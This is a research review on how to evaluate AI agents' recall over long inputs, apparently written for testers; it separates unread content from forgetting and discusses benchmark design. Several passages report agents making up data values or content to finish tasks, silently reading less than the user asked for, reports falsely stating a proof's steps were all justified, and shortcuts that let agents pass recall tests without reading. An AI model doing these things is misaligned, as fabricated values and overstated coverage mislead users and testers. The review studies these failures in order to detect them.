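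The searching agent that answered 94% of the research questions nearly always failed on OOLONG-Pairs, although that task had only 32,000 tokens of text and the research questions came with 6 to 11 million. The size of an input is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an agent should read. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to matter much. The recursive model still scored 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs when it could write code but not call another model, so recursive calls explain only part of its advantage.

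A task that needs every item doesn't always require a model to load every item. In the 100-file example, a short script could total the labelled numbers. But no simple script can decide whether each of 100 contracts is unfair, so a model has to read each one. A recursive model can divide that reading among many calls, so that little of the text enters the context of the model that writes the final answer.

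Audits are especially sensitive to skipped files. If four of 100 files contain a defect and an agent opens 60 at random, it has a 60% chance of opening any particular defective file but only a 12% chance of opening all four. The agent could probably find one example of a defect but probably not produce a complete list.

Selective reading is weakest at proving that something is absent. If a search for "password" returns nothing, the word does not occur, but a file could still contain a login code under another name.

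### Relevant text that no search term matches

Agents that search by exact words miss text that is worded differently. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search this way and found that it could fail because of a different spelling or a missing accent. Exact search also returns matches in file order rather than by relevance, so the right passage can be far down the list, and agents often look only at the top. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), 56.2% of one agent's commands were searches that kept only the first results. Keeping only the first results is sensible when looking for one fact, but it would drop items from a total without warning.

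Liu and colleagues measured how often different search methods found at least 80% of the marked evidence for 741 questions about long documents. Simple word matching did so for 39.5% of the questions, and a method that also used similarity of meaning did so for 65.3%. These figures are for the search methods alone, and an agent can search again with different words.

Searching again helps only if the agent can come up with a better query. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests agents on stored facts about a user that matter to a request but do not resemble it. One example concerns lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A relevant fact might be that the user has a cat, but neither a search for "lilies" nor a search for what could make lilies dangerous to this user would find it. An agent that could search up to fifteen times scored below 8%. An agent with the whole record in its context would at least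 have the fact available.

Literature searches have a similar problem. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents had to find earlier papers that inspired new research. About half of the relevant papers never appeared in any of an agent's search results.

### When the user asks for a full reading

In Belcak and colleagues' tests, the question was known in advance and the agent had instructions to read selectively. A user who asks an agent to read every file may have neither a precise question nor any interest in saving tokens. A buyer reviewing a company's contracts before an acquisition, for example, wants to find problems that nobody has thought to search for. In OverclaimBench, which used open-ended reviews of this kind, agents almost never reported a defect unless they had loaded all the evidence for it.

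An agent may still have good reasons to suggest a method that uses fewer resources, and the user can then accept or refuse. If the agent silently searches instead, the user unknowingly takes on a risk. Belcak and colleagues' results do not justify searching silently, because they show only that searching is enough to answer particular questions.

### What a searching agent's score measures

A high score from a searching agent is poor evidence about recall, because the agent may have had very little to remember. In Belcak and colleagues' needle test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80% of the questions correctly when it received about 108,000 tokens per question, and 100% when it searched and used about 1,600. Since the model was the same, the rise shows that the agent could find the needle and read a short passage, not that it had better recall over long contexts.

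Some benchmarks for search agents do not test whether an agent can search thoroughly. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) points out that, with a good query, the search engine can list and select the documents for the agent. The score then mainly measures how well the agent writes queries.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it combines answers lost by missing documents with any lost after finding them. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), each agent retrieved an average share of relevant documents that was 4.6 to 14.0 points higher than its share of correct answers. Agents therefore lost some answers by missing documents and probably lost others after finding them.

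## How filler and regular arithmetic let a model answer without reading

A tester can accidentally build a recall test that an agent can pass without reading most of the text. Writing 500,000 tokens by hand is slow, so testers tend to generate their files with a program, and a simple program repeats the same filler and produces numbers that follow a rule. Skipping the filler and calculating the numbers from the rule may be sensible if the user only wants the answer, but then the test doesn't measure recall.

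### A total from three files

Suppose the tester fills the 100-file folder by formula, so that file k holds the number 3k + 4. The first three files then hold 7, 10 and 13. Two of them suggest the rule and the third confirms it. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, so the total is

3 × 5,050 + 4 × 100 = 15,550.

The agent has loaded 15,000 of the 500,000 tokens, or 3%, and its answer is correct.

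If a single file breaks the rule, say file 57 holds 490 instead of 175, the true total is 15,865, but an agent that trusts the rule will report 15,550. An agent that read everything but forgot file 57 would report 15,375, so the wrong total helps distinguish unread files from forgotten ones. An agent that opens three files at random has only a 3% chance of seeing the exception. With ten exceptions in the folder, it would miss all of them 73% of the time.

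Random numbers remove the rule, but the scoring also has to be strict. If 100 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, their expected total is 50,050. An agent that knew only the range and the count could give that figure without opening a file. It would be exactly right about once in 7,000 tries, but within 5% of the true total about 61% of the time. Some benchmarks give credit for near misses. Oolong, which Cao and colleagues used, scores a numerical answer as 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one still earns 0.75 points.

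A script can still add up 100 labelled values when the numbers are random. Varied prose makes this much harder. One file might say that a depot had four hundred and eighty-two crates left, and another that a choir sold 61 tickets and gave away 12, when only tickets sold should be included. A script that looks for digits would miss the number in the first file and pick up an extra one in the second.

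The chain of file names doesn't force the agent to read in order either. A directory listing shows all 100 names at once, and since numbers have the same total in any order, the agent can ignore the chain. Adding files outside the chain makes the listing less useful, but one search for "next file" still returns every link in about 100 short lines. To prevent this, the tester can make the next name depend on something the agent has to work out, such as the last three digits of its running total. A script could follow even that chain if the numbers were labelled, so the tester needs the varied prose as well.

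### Six shortcuts and their traces

Most shortcuts leave a recognisable trace in the log of tool calls.

| Shortcut | Trace in the log | Change that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping repetitive filler | Partial reads that start at the same line in every file | Different filler in each file, with the number at an unpredictable depth |
| Searching for a label | One search that returns matching lines from many files | Varied wording with no shared label |
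| Sampling the start of files | Commands that print only the first lines of each file | Essential facts near the end, or later text that corrects an earlier figure |
| Scripting the calculation | A program that opens the files, followed by a result containing only the total | Numbers in varied prose, among other numbers that don't count |
| Extrapolating a pattern | A few files opened, then an answer covering all of them | Random values, or exceptions to the rule |
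| Answering from prior knowledge | A correct answer although no tool result contains the evidence | Invented facts that can't be in the training data |

A tester sometimes needs the answer as well as the log to identify the shortcut. An agent that extrapolates and one that gives up early may both open three files and stop, but the first gives a total for all 100 files, while the second usually has only a partial sum.

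Repetitive filler can also distort coverage measurements. Smyth and colleagues' measure excludes lines that occur in more than one file, which works well for folders of varied documents. But if all 100 files contain the same filler, only the lines with the number and the next file's name count. A search that returned just those two lines from each file would load about 40 of every 5,000 tokens, or 0.8% of the text, and still score 100% on coverage.

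The way a tester stores the text affects which shortcut an agent takes, so two tests with identical text can produce quite different logs. Cao and colleagues gave Codex the same 100,000 web pages either as separate files in folders or as one file. With one file, Codex averaged about 31 searches and less than one extraction of a range of lines, and its accuracy on 100 questions was 83%. With folders, it averaged 18 searches and 4.5 extractions, and its accuracy was 89%.

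Varied prose stops a simple script but may not stop an agent that keeps revising its script. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the last spell that a character cast in each episode of a 385,000-token transcript. Its first script missed many of these spells. The agent looked at the output, found spell references that its patterns did not cover and rewrote the script. It read more of the transcript than a one-line search would have returned, but far less than the whole. The tester could stop the agent from running code, much as Shin removed batch tools, but the result would then apply only to agents that cannot run code.

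Smyth and colleagues' folder for the proof review contains a running log that discusses 96 of the 240 proofs individually. An agent could use this log to write knowledgeably about proofs it had never opened. The log includes a warning that the proof files are the authoritative source, and reading the log doesn't count towards coverage.

### Replacing repeated addition with multiplication

A model can also take a shortcut when the whole problem is in its prompt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to add up the same number repeated between 5 and 300 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% at every length, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions onwards. GPT-4o Mini failed on most of the long sums but returned to 100% at 100 repetitions. According to Patil and colleagues, Haiku recognised the pattern and multiplied, turning 300 fives into 300 × 5, and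 GPT-4o Mini may have done so only some of the time.

Another of their tests used sums of varying single digits, such as 2 + 3 + 4 + 9. Every model's accuracy, including Haiku's, collapsed when these sums had 251 terms or more. Haiku's perfect score on 300 identical terms therefore probably depended on their regularity and not on an ability to keep track of 300 items. A 100-file test in which every file held the same number would have the same flaw.

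The researchers also tested whether the other models failed because they couldn't do the arithmetic or because they lost count. They paired each repeated sum with a control problem that expressed the same result as a power, which left no repeated terms to count. If a model solved the control but not the sum, they concluded that it had miscounted. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't the proof they call it. Calculating a power is a different operation from adding a long row of numbers, so a model could pass the control and still make a mistake in the addition.

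The control helps explain why other models failed, but it does not test how Haiku succeeded. The paper's main text presents the switch to multiplication as a fact, while an appendix calls it only the most plausible explanation. Multiplication is also an incomplete explanation, because Haiku still needed the number of terms. Any answer within 0.5% counted as correct, so a model that counted 299 terms instead of 300 would have passed. But Haiku was also right at 100 and 150 repetitions, where an error of one term would have been too large.

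Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from late 2024, and the other models are also old, so the lengths at which they failed don't indicate the limits of current models. Newer models are much better at mathematics and presumably more likely to detect such a pattern, so regular arithmetic is an even worse test of their memory.

### Final answers and intermediate states

Shortcuts are harder when a test asks about the middle of a task as well as its result. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models this way in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. The models received a program's source code and input and had to predict what the program would do, without running it or using any other tool. The 400 cases came from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests.

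Each case had four questions. Two asked for the program's final output, one with an input that led to a short run and one with an input that led to a longer run. The other two asked for the values of certain variables during the longer run, either partway through a loop or just after the loop ended. The table gives results for the four models at their high reasoning settings.

| Model | Final output, short run | Final output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
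|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The four models scored nearly the same on the output of short runs, but the best and worst were 49 points apart on the values inside the loop.

In one case, a long run has a short solution. The program counts the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that meet a logical condition. The input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The final count is 251,502, or 501 × 502. With one, two, three and four repetitions, the count is 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. A model that worked through the first few steps could spot the rule and skip the rest, just as an agent could infer 100 numbers from three files.

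The question about the middle of this run is harder to answer with the rule because it asks for the count after 501 steps, halfway through a repetition. The rule gives 250 × 251 = 62,750 for the 250 complete repetitions, and the extra step adds 500, for a total of 63,250. A model could still calculate this without going through every step, but it would have to understand the program better.

Chen and colleagues point out that a model's score doesn't show whether it followed every step, derived a formula or recognised a familiar algorithm. They also warn against attributing the fall from 93.0% to 77.0% entirely to length, because longer inputs can lead the program through different branches and produce larger numbers or longer answers. Still, in 2,397 pairs of answers about the same Python programs, 528 went from right to wrong with the longer input and only 147 went from wrong to right.

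The questions about variables add a further complication because they require several values in a structured format. In the case above, the values just after the loop include the final count, so the model has little extra to calculate but must report two more variables. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.5% on such questions, compared with 77.0% on final outputs. It may sometimes have reached the right output without working out all the variables, or the gap may reflect the extra chances for error in a question with several parts.

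In the 100-file example, the tester could ask for the running total after file 48 as well as the final total. This would catch an agent that guessed the final total, but not one that knew the rule, because it could calculate the running total as 3 × 1,176 + 4 × 48 = 3,720. Intermediate questions are useful only when the values are irregular.

### Comprehension tests that models passed without the passage

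Researchers found similar flaws in reading tests before the current generation of language models. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on two altered versions of five popular question sets. One version paired each passage with a random question. The other kept the question but replaced the passage, in some cases with gibberish that contained the possible answers in random places.

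Many models did well on reading tests without the full input. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions, a model with no useful question scored above 50%. On another bAbI task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for one given the story too. A test based on children's books gave 20 sentences and asked for a missing word in the 21st. When the missing word was a name, a model scored 22.8% with only the last of the 20 sentences and 22.6% with all 20, so the other 19 did not raise its score.

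Scores on two of the sets fell more when the passage or the question was removed. One set used CNN news articles with the names replaced by placeholders, so that a model couldn't rely on facts it had learned about particular people. The score on this set fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage and to 38.3% without the question. The other set, SQuAD, required the model to pick out the exact words of the answer from the passage. The SQuAD score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question. Kaushik and Lipton recommended reporting such partial-input baselines for every new test and showing how much of the passage a model needs.

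Current models have far more general knowledge than those of 2018, which makes the problem worse. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems could use general knowledge to beat random guessing with only part of a passage or none of it. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, average accuracy on one task was 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The models could give the target date for malaria goals from memory, since 2030 is widely known. But when asked how many obstacles a document had named, a model without the text answered "many" instead of two.

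The 0.31 means that a correct answer to those questions is no evidence of reading, although models with the document may still have read the relevant passages. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in a search benchmark. They gave GPT-5 a random sample of about 100,000 tokens from a collection of 750 million, roughly 0.01% of the text. It still answered 20% of the questions correctly, probably because the material was in its training data.

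*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) sets two conditions for a good test. Models should be able to do the task when the text is short, so that a failure on a long text is due mainly to length, and they should be unable to do it without the text. At 2,000 tokens, nearly all the models tested scored almost perfectly, which met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, only the questions, and both failed. A larger model might know or guess more, so testers should run this check on the strongest model they plan to evaluate.

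Smyth and colleagues applied a stricter version to their planted defects. A model given all the relevant files and nothing else had to report the defect, and a model given a repaired version had to report nothing. When the evidence spanned several files, a model given any smaller combination of them also had to report nothing. This rules out the flaw in the children's book test, at least at the level of whole files.

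None of these checks can catch a model that loads the text but still relies on prior knowledge. Smyth and colleagues saw signs of this when a model approved their single defective proof. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, yet the reports stated that every step was justified. The log of such a run shows that the model loaded the full text, and only the report's content reveals the problem. One of the few ways to detect this reliance is to make a small but important change to a familiar document, as they did.

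### Evidence that agents extrapolate across files

No published study appears to directly measure how often agents open a few files and infer the values in the rest. The 3k + 4 example shows only that an agent could do this. The closest evidence is about related behaviour.

Some developers tell models to extrapolate. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) includes a prompt that lets a model request samples of data files before analysing them. If the file names differ only by date, the prompt allows the model to look at one or a few and assume that the others are similar. This is a sensible way to learn which columns the files contain, but assuming that the numbers are also similar would be a serious mistake. A model can therefore leave files unread because of the harness's instructions rather than by its own choice.

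Other studies describe agents that invent values. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive computer tasks, such as processing insurance claims. Agents could often do a single item correctly but failed to complete the whole set. In one run, an agent made a planning error and then entered a plausible date and payment amount that it had not found in any source. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also found agents making up content to finish a task. In another example, an agent could not read the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web instead.

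An agent that has not read a file may invent the payment or calculate it from a pattern. A tester could distinguish the two with the version of the 100-file task in which file 57 breaks the rule. An agent that extrapolates will report exactly 15,550, which an agent that invents numbers is very unlikely to reach by chance. Repeating the test with more or less obvious rules would show how readily agents rely on a pattern.

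## What models retain and combine across many sequential reads

An agent that reads all 100 files in the running example can still report the wrong total. Depending on the task, it may have to recall an early item, such as the number in file 3, long after reading it. It may have to keep a running state, such as the total so far, and update it after each file. Or it may have to connect facts that make sense only in light of one another. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a falling score on a long reading task doesn't by itself show that the model forgets.

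### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. In the 100-file example, 99% accuracy per file gives 0.99^100, the 37% chance of a perfect run. The errors need not be lapses of recall, and the model is as accurate at the last step as at the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

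H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The task length H at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. On a 100-step task, these two models would score 37% and 90%. A tester might conclude that the second has a much better memory, although the two differ by less than one error per 100 steps.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models keep a constant accuracy. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The dictionary stayed in the prompt, so unread content can't explain any mistakes.

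The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate, that result would require an accuracy of about 95% on every turn, including the first. Its first-turn accuracy was higher than that, so its accuracy must have fallen on later turns, and the turn-by-turn scores confirm this.

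The models could look up numbers and add them, but they became unreliable when they had to do both while keeping a running total. When researchers tested each operation alone, the models were nearly perfect over many turns. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to add each one to their last total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number.

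### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The fall in accuracy could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy, as it did in tests with pasted text. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

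Length alone had little effect on larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they lost accuracy when it contained mistakes.

Reasoning before each answer removed the problem in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking. Deleting older turns helped much more than checking, because a running total depends only on the latest value. Belcak and colleagues' single-action contexts rely on the same property. Neither deletion nor single-action contexts would suit a task that later requires an item from an early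 turn.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could add up in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled no more than six.

If errors are independent, these results imply that GPT-5 would add up 100 numbers correctly about 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 83%. Therefore, if a strong reasoning model has all the numbers in one compact list and still gets a 100-file total wrong, faulty addition is an unlikely cause. It is harder to rule out when the numbers are spread over 500,000 tokens.

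### A counter that held and early records that did not

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored recall and running state separately within the same runs. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received 400 ledger records one at a time, each with a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to write how many records it had received, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Some codes reappeared after 5, 40, 150 or 300 records.

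The counter was right on all 8,000 steps of the 20 runs, and again on all 8,000 when Serval repeated the experiment on a second machine. Recognition of duplicates got worse during a run, with the chance of a first error on any given step rising from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Some of these errors were missed duplicates. In the second half, the model missed 4% of the codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, 25% of those from 150 records earlier and 10% of those from 300 records earlier. In the rest, the model reported a new code as a duplicate, which happened once in the first halves of the 20 runs and 39 times in the second halves.

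The missed duplicates are recall failures in the strict sense. The model had to copy the random string, which showed that it was reading each new record, and the longest prompt took up only 24,401 of the 40,960 available tokens, so every early record was still in the context. The experiment doesn't show exactly what made recall harder, because a code can return after 300 records only late in a run, when the context is also longer and the model has seen more codes. Larger models did much better. After step 173, Qwen3-32B's error rate on duplicates was about 1/28 of Qwen3-8B's.

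Serval's counter worked where Sinha and colleagues' running total failed because a counter is far easier to maintain. The model only had to add one to the number it had just written, which it could do by continuing a pattern. When Serval replaced one of the model's counts with a number that was 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This persistence of a single mistake isn't quite self-conditioning, in which old mistakes make new ones more likely.

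When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's running count went wrong in every run, and on one machine 63% of all lines had a wrong count. Its accuracy on the code and the sum changed far less. Several kinds of block disrupted the count, including a list of the codes already seen. That list cut errors on duplicates by about three-quarters on one machine, but the count still went wrong in every run. Notes that a harness adds to help recall can therefore disrupt a running state.

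Reminding the model of the correct count before each record prevented counter errors. In a follow-up with 20 runs of 200 records, the model made these errors in 15 runs with irrelevant text alone, in 19 when Serval added neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error often had no lasting effect.

These results suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on repeating its total from one message to the next. The irrelevant blocks added roughly 800 tokens to the prompt, while each file in the 100-file example puts 5,000 tokens between updates. But Serval's software had the correct count and could supply it. An agent adding up numbers from varied prose has no such source, although a script could at least do the addition and store the result.

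### A chain of 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested whether a model can carry exact values through a long series of tool calls. They had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character code derived from a piece of text. The procedure updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. Each round takes three tool calls, and starting and finishing take four more, for a total of 196. The tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to pass the right numbers to the right tool in the right order.

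MD5 is a good choice because it has no pattern to extrapolate, unlike the regular sums that models can solve by multiplication. Pai and Xian also avoided well-known inputs whose hashes the model might have memorised. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model carried out every step.

With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got it right, or 62%. At 99% accuracy per call, only about 14% would have succeeded, so the model's accuracy per call in these runs was closer to 99.8%. Another 71 runs never produced a hash, and if all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20%. Some of those were development runs that the researchers aborted, so the real rate is probably between 20% and 62%.

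The most common new error in the failed runs was misplacing one of the four numbers when reordering them at the end of a round. The model still had the numbers in its context, so the error was in updating the state rather than a loss of text. In seven of the long failed runs, the model instead jumped from round 39 to round 48, so the results of the skipped calls never entered its context. Missing text can therefore cause failures even in a test where every step is compulsory.

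The harness mattered more than anything else the researchers changed. The model could finish the task when the harness returned its earlier reasoning with each new call, but the runs failed when the harness left that reasoning out. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Since the text was still in the context, the model apparently needs its reasoning to be in the part of the prompt where it appeared during training. Someone who didn't know how the provider handled reasoning could easily mistake these failures for poor recall.

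This isn't true of all models or tasks. Sinha and colleagues also removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the Qwen3 reasoning models they tested remained accurate. In their task, though, each visible answer contained the whole state in a single number.

### The same task in a larger environment

In the experiments described so far, the researchers or their tools supplied each item in turn. An agent in ordinary use also has to decide what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 tasks in simulated workplaces with email, calendars, databases and online shops. In one task, the agent had to collect the details of all final exams from a course website and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same and enlarged the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. A run succeeded only if the final result was entirely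 correct.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Unread content seems to cause much of these declines, though they look like severe forgetting. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, even as the amount to read kept growing. In one run, an agent had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. In another run, the agent ignored the exam details in the emails.

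Other failures happened after an agent had loaded the text. One agent correctly identified a machine's vibration reading as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. This could be a recall failure or a copying error.

The table also reflects two effects unrelated to the model's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 have context windows of about 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text when a run exceeded them. A larger environment can also contain more exams, and one wrong entry fails the whole task, so small errors add up here too. Zeng and colleagues did not measure each cause's contribution, so the scores can't be used to estimate recall.

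Their best remedy was to let the model write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result. In the 128,000-token environment, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. The cause of these gains is ambiguous in the same way. Such a program keeps long outputs out of the context, which leaves less to recall, but it can also fetch every page of results in a loop, which improves coverage.

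### Links between facts

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests whether models can follow a long investigation in which new evidence changes the meaning of old evidence. It uses 24 fictional case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. For example, a laboratory sample might turn out to be contaminated, and the model must work out which conclusions no longer hold and which have other support. Other questions ask it to put a chain of related events in order. Arya removed the questions that models could answer without the file, which left 1,414.

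Some models received the whole case file, while others used search or memory software that selected parts of it. In another condition, Arya replaced the file with the structured record used to generate it, which spelled out how the facts depended on one another. The best model with this record answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.4% for the best system in the other conditions. A shorter prompt can't explain the difference, because prompts with the structured record were longer on average than those with the case file.

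Models struggled with long chains even when the links were supplied. On the questions about ordering events, accuracy fell from 100% for chains of three or four links to 50% for chains of 10. This drop is steeper than a constant chance of error at every link would produce. At a constant rate, 50% accuracy over 10 links would mean about 93% per link, and the model would get only about 76% of four-link chains right. Each link therefore seems to become harder as the chain gets longer. The decline is mainly evidence of trouble combining facts, although the model still had to find the right entries in a long record.

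The search systems provide further evidence of this trouble. They gave the model only selected passages, in prompts of about 7,500 to 9,000 tokens. The model answered 20.6% of the questions correctly when the passages included all the necessary evidence, compared with 1.3% when some was missing. It therefore usually failed even with all the evidence, and the prompts were too short for context length to be a likely cause. Not every failure was a mistake in reasoning. Declining to answer also counted as a failure, and with the search systems, models declined on almost half of all questions.

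Models with the whole file loaded averaged 14.8%. This figure doesn't show whether they failed to find the relevant facts or found them and combined them badly.

All of these scores need some allowance for imperfect questions. In a check of 200 questions, the majority answer of three human annotators matched the official answer 86.3% of the time. In another sample of 60, people who received only the relevant evidence scored 63.0%. The structured record also omitted some details in the written file. On simple questions about times and sequences, the best score was 23.5% with the record and 35.3% with the file. A result of 54.6% therefore probably understates how well these models could reason from complete evidence.

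### Facts discarded before they matter

Some agents read a long document in pieces and keep only a short set of notes, which they rewrite after each piece. These agents load all of the text, so their coverage is 100%, but they have to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *MemReread*. The question might be how many events of a certain type took place in City A. Early passages mention events at Location M, and only a much later passage explains that Location M is in City A. An agent that dropped the early passages as irrelevant can't count those events, even by searching its old notes, because it never recorded them.

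The same could happen in the 100-file example. Suppose an agent has kept only a correct running total, and then reads in file 61 that one supplier's figures were wrong and should be left out. The agent can't subtract them, because it no longer has the separate numbers or the suppliers' names.

Ji and colleagues have the agent reread the document if its final notes aren't enough to answer the question. The agent writes a narrower question and goes through the whole text with it in mind, up to three times. They tested a 4-billion-parameter version on questions that connect facts from several Wikipedia articles, in texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It averaged 58.4%, compared with 44.6% for MemAgent, a similar system that reads only once. The extra passes made it three to four times slower.

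Much of the gain seems to come just from rereading the text. An agent that read four copies of the document in a row, without writing narrower questions, averaged 54.4%. Searching for the missing facts instead of rereading gave 34.5%, lower than MemAgent's single reading.

A fact lost because of how the agent took notes is neither a recall failure nor unread content, as with early compaction. A tester who measured only coverage would see a perfect score and probably wrongly blame the model's memory.

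### Which declines show recall failure

Some studies of long chains don't establish that the agent loaded the evidence. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 web research questions that each require an average of 12.1 intermediate conclusions. Agents were less likely to get everything right as the number of conclusions rose, but the scoring covers only what an agent states in its answer, not what it read. On a measure that credits a conclusion only if the ones it depends on are also correct, GPT-5.5 with web search scored 70.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.1% with no search tool, so it must have drawn on its training and the images supplied with the questions. The decline with longer chains is therefore weak evidence about whether agents retain what they read.

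| Result | Was the needed text in the context? | What the errors mainly show |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running total | Yes | Faulty updating of a state, made worse by earlier mistakes |
| Serval, missed duplicates | Yes | Recall failure |
| Serval, counter with irrelevant text | Yes | Faulty updating of a state |
| Pai and Xian, MD5 | Yes, except for skipped rounds | Values in the wrong place, and skipped steps |
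| Zeng and colleagues, larger environments | Not verified | A mixture of unread content and other errors |
| Arya, links supplied | Yes | Mainly faulty combination |
| Arya, whole case file | Yes | Recall and combination errors that the score can't separate |
| Ji and colleagues, one reading with notes | Loaded, then discarded | Information lost in note-taking |
| Guo and colleagues, web research | Not verified | Unclear |

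Serval's missed duplicates are the only result that isolates recall failure during step-by-step reading, and they come from an 8-billion-parameter model that wasn't allowed to reason. Much broader evidence shows that models make errors when updating a state or combining facts. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unknown how often those models forget a file they have opened.

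## How to design a test that separates recall limits from unread content

An agent's score on a long reading task depends on how much text it loaded and what it did with that text. To separate the two, a tester can give the same model the same files under several conditions, changing one thing at a time. The 100-file example needs some preparation before it can be used this way.

### Preparing the files

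The tester creates two versions of the folder, each with 100 files of 5,000 tokens. In the open version, shortcuts work because the numbers follow the rule 3k + 4, each number is on a labelled line, and the filler repeats. In the blocked version, the numbers are random, the wording and filler vary between files, and each file also contains decoy numbers. Either version fits in a 1-million-token window.

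Before any run, the tester should record which lines give each number and check that these lines are enough to answer the question. *CONTEXTBENCH* ran this kind of check on the code that developers had marked, but required only one of five attempted repairs to pass the project's tests. This standard is lenient, since one success shows only that a repair is possible. For a sum of 100 numbers, the tester can require the right total in nearly every attempt.

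Longer versions of a test often contain more work as well as more text, as with GraphWalks. In *Oolong* (2025), the benchmark of labelling and counting tasks, GPT-5's score on the synthetic tasks fell from 85.6% with 8,000 tokens to 46.4% with 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9% to 62.4%. Nearly every entry counts towards the answer, so the longer inputs also gave the models more entries to label. To separate the effects of length and workload in the 100-file test, the tester can keep all 100 numbers and vary the filler from 100 to 5,000 tokens per file. In a separate series, the tester can keep the length at 500,000 tokens and vary how many files contain a number.

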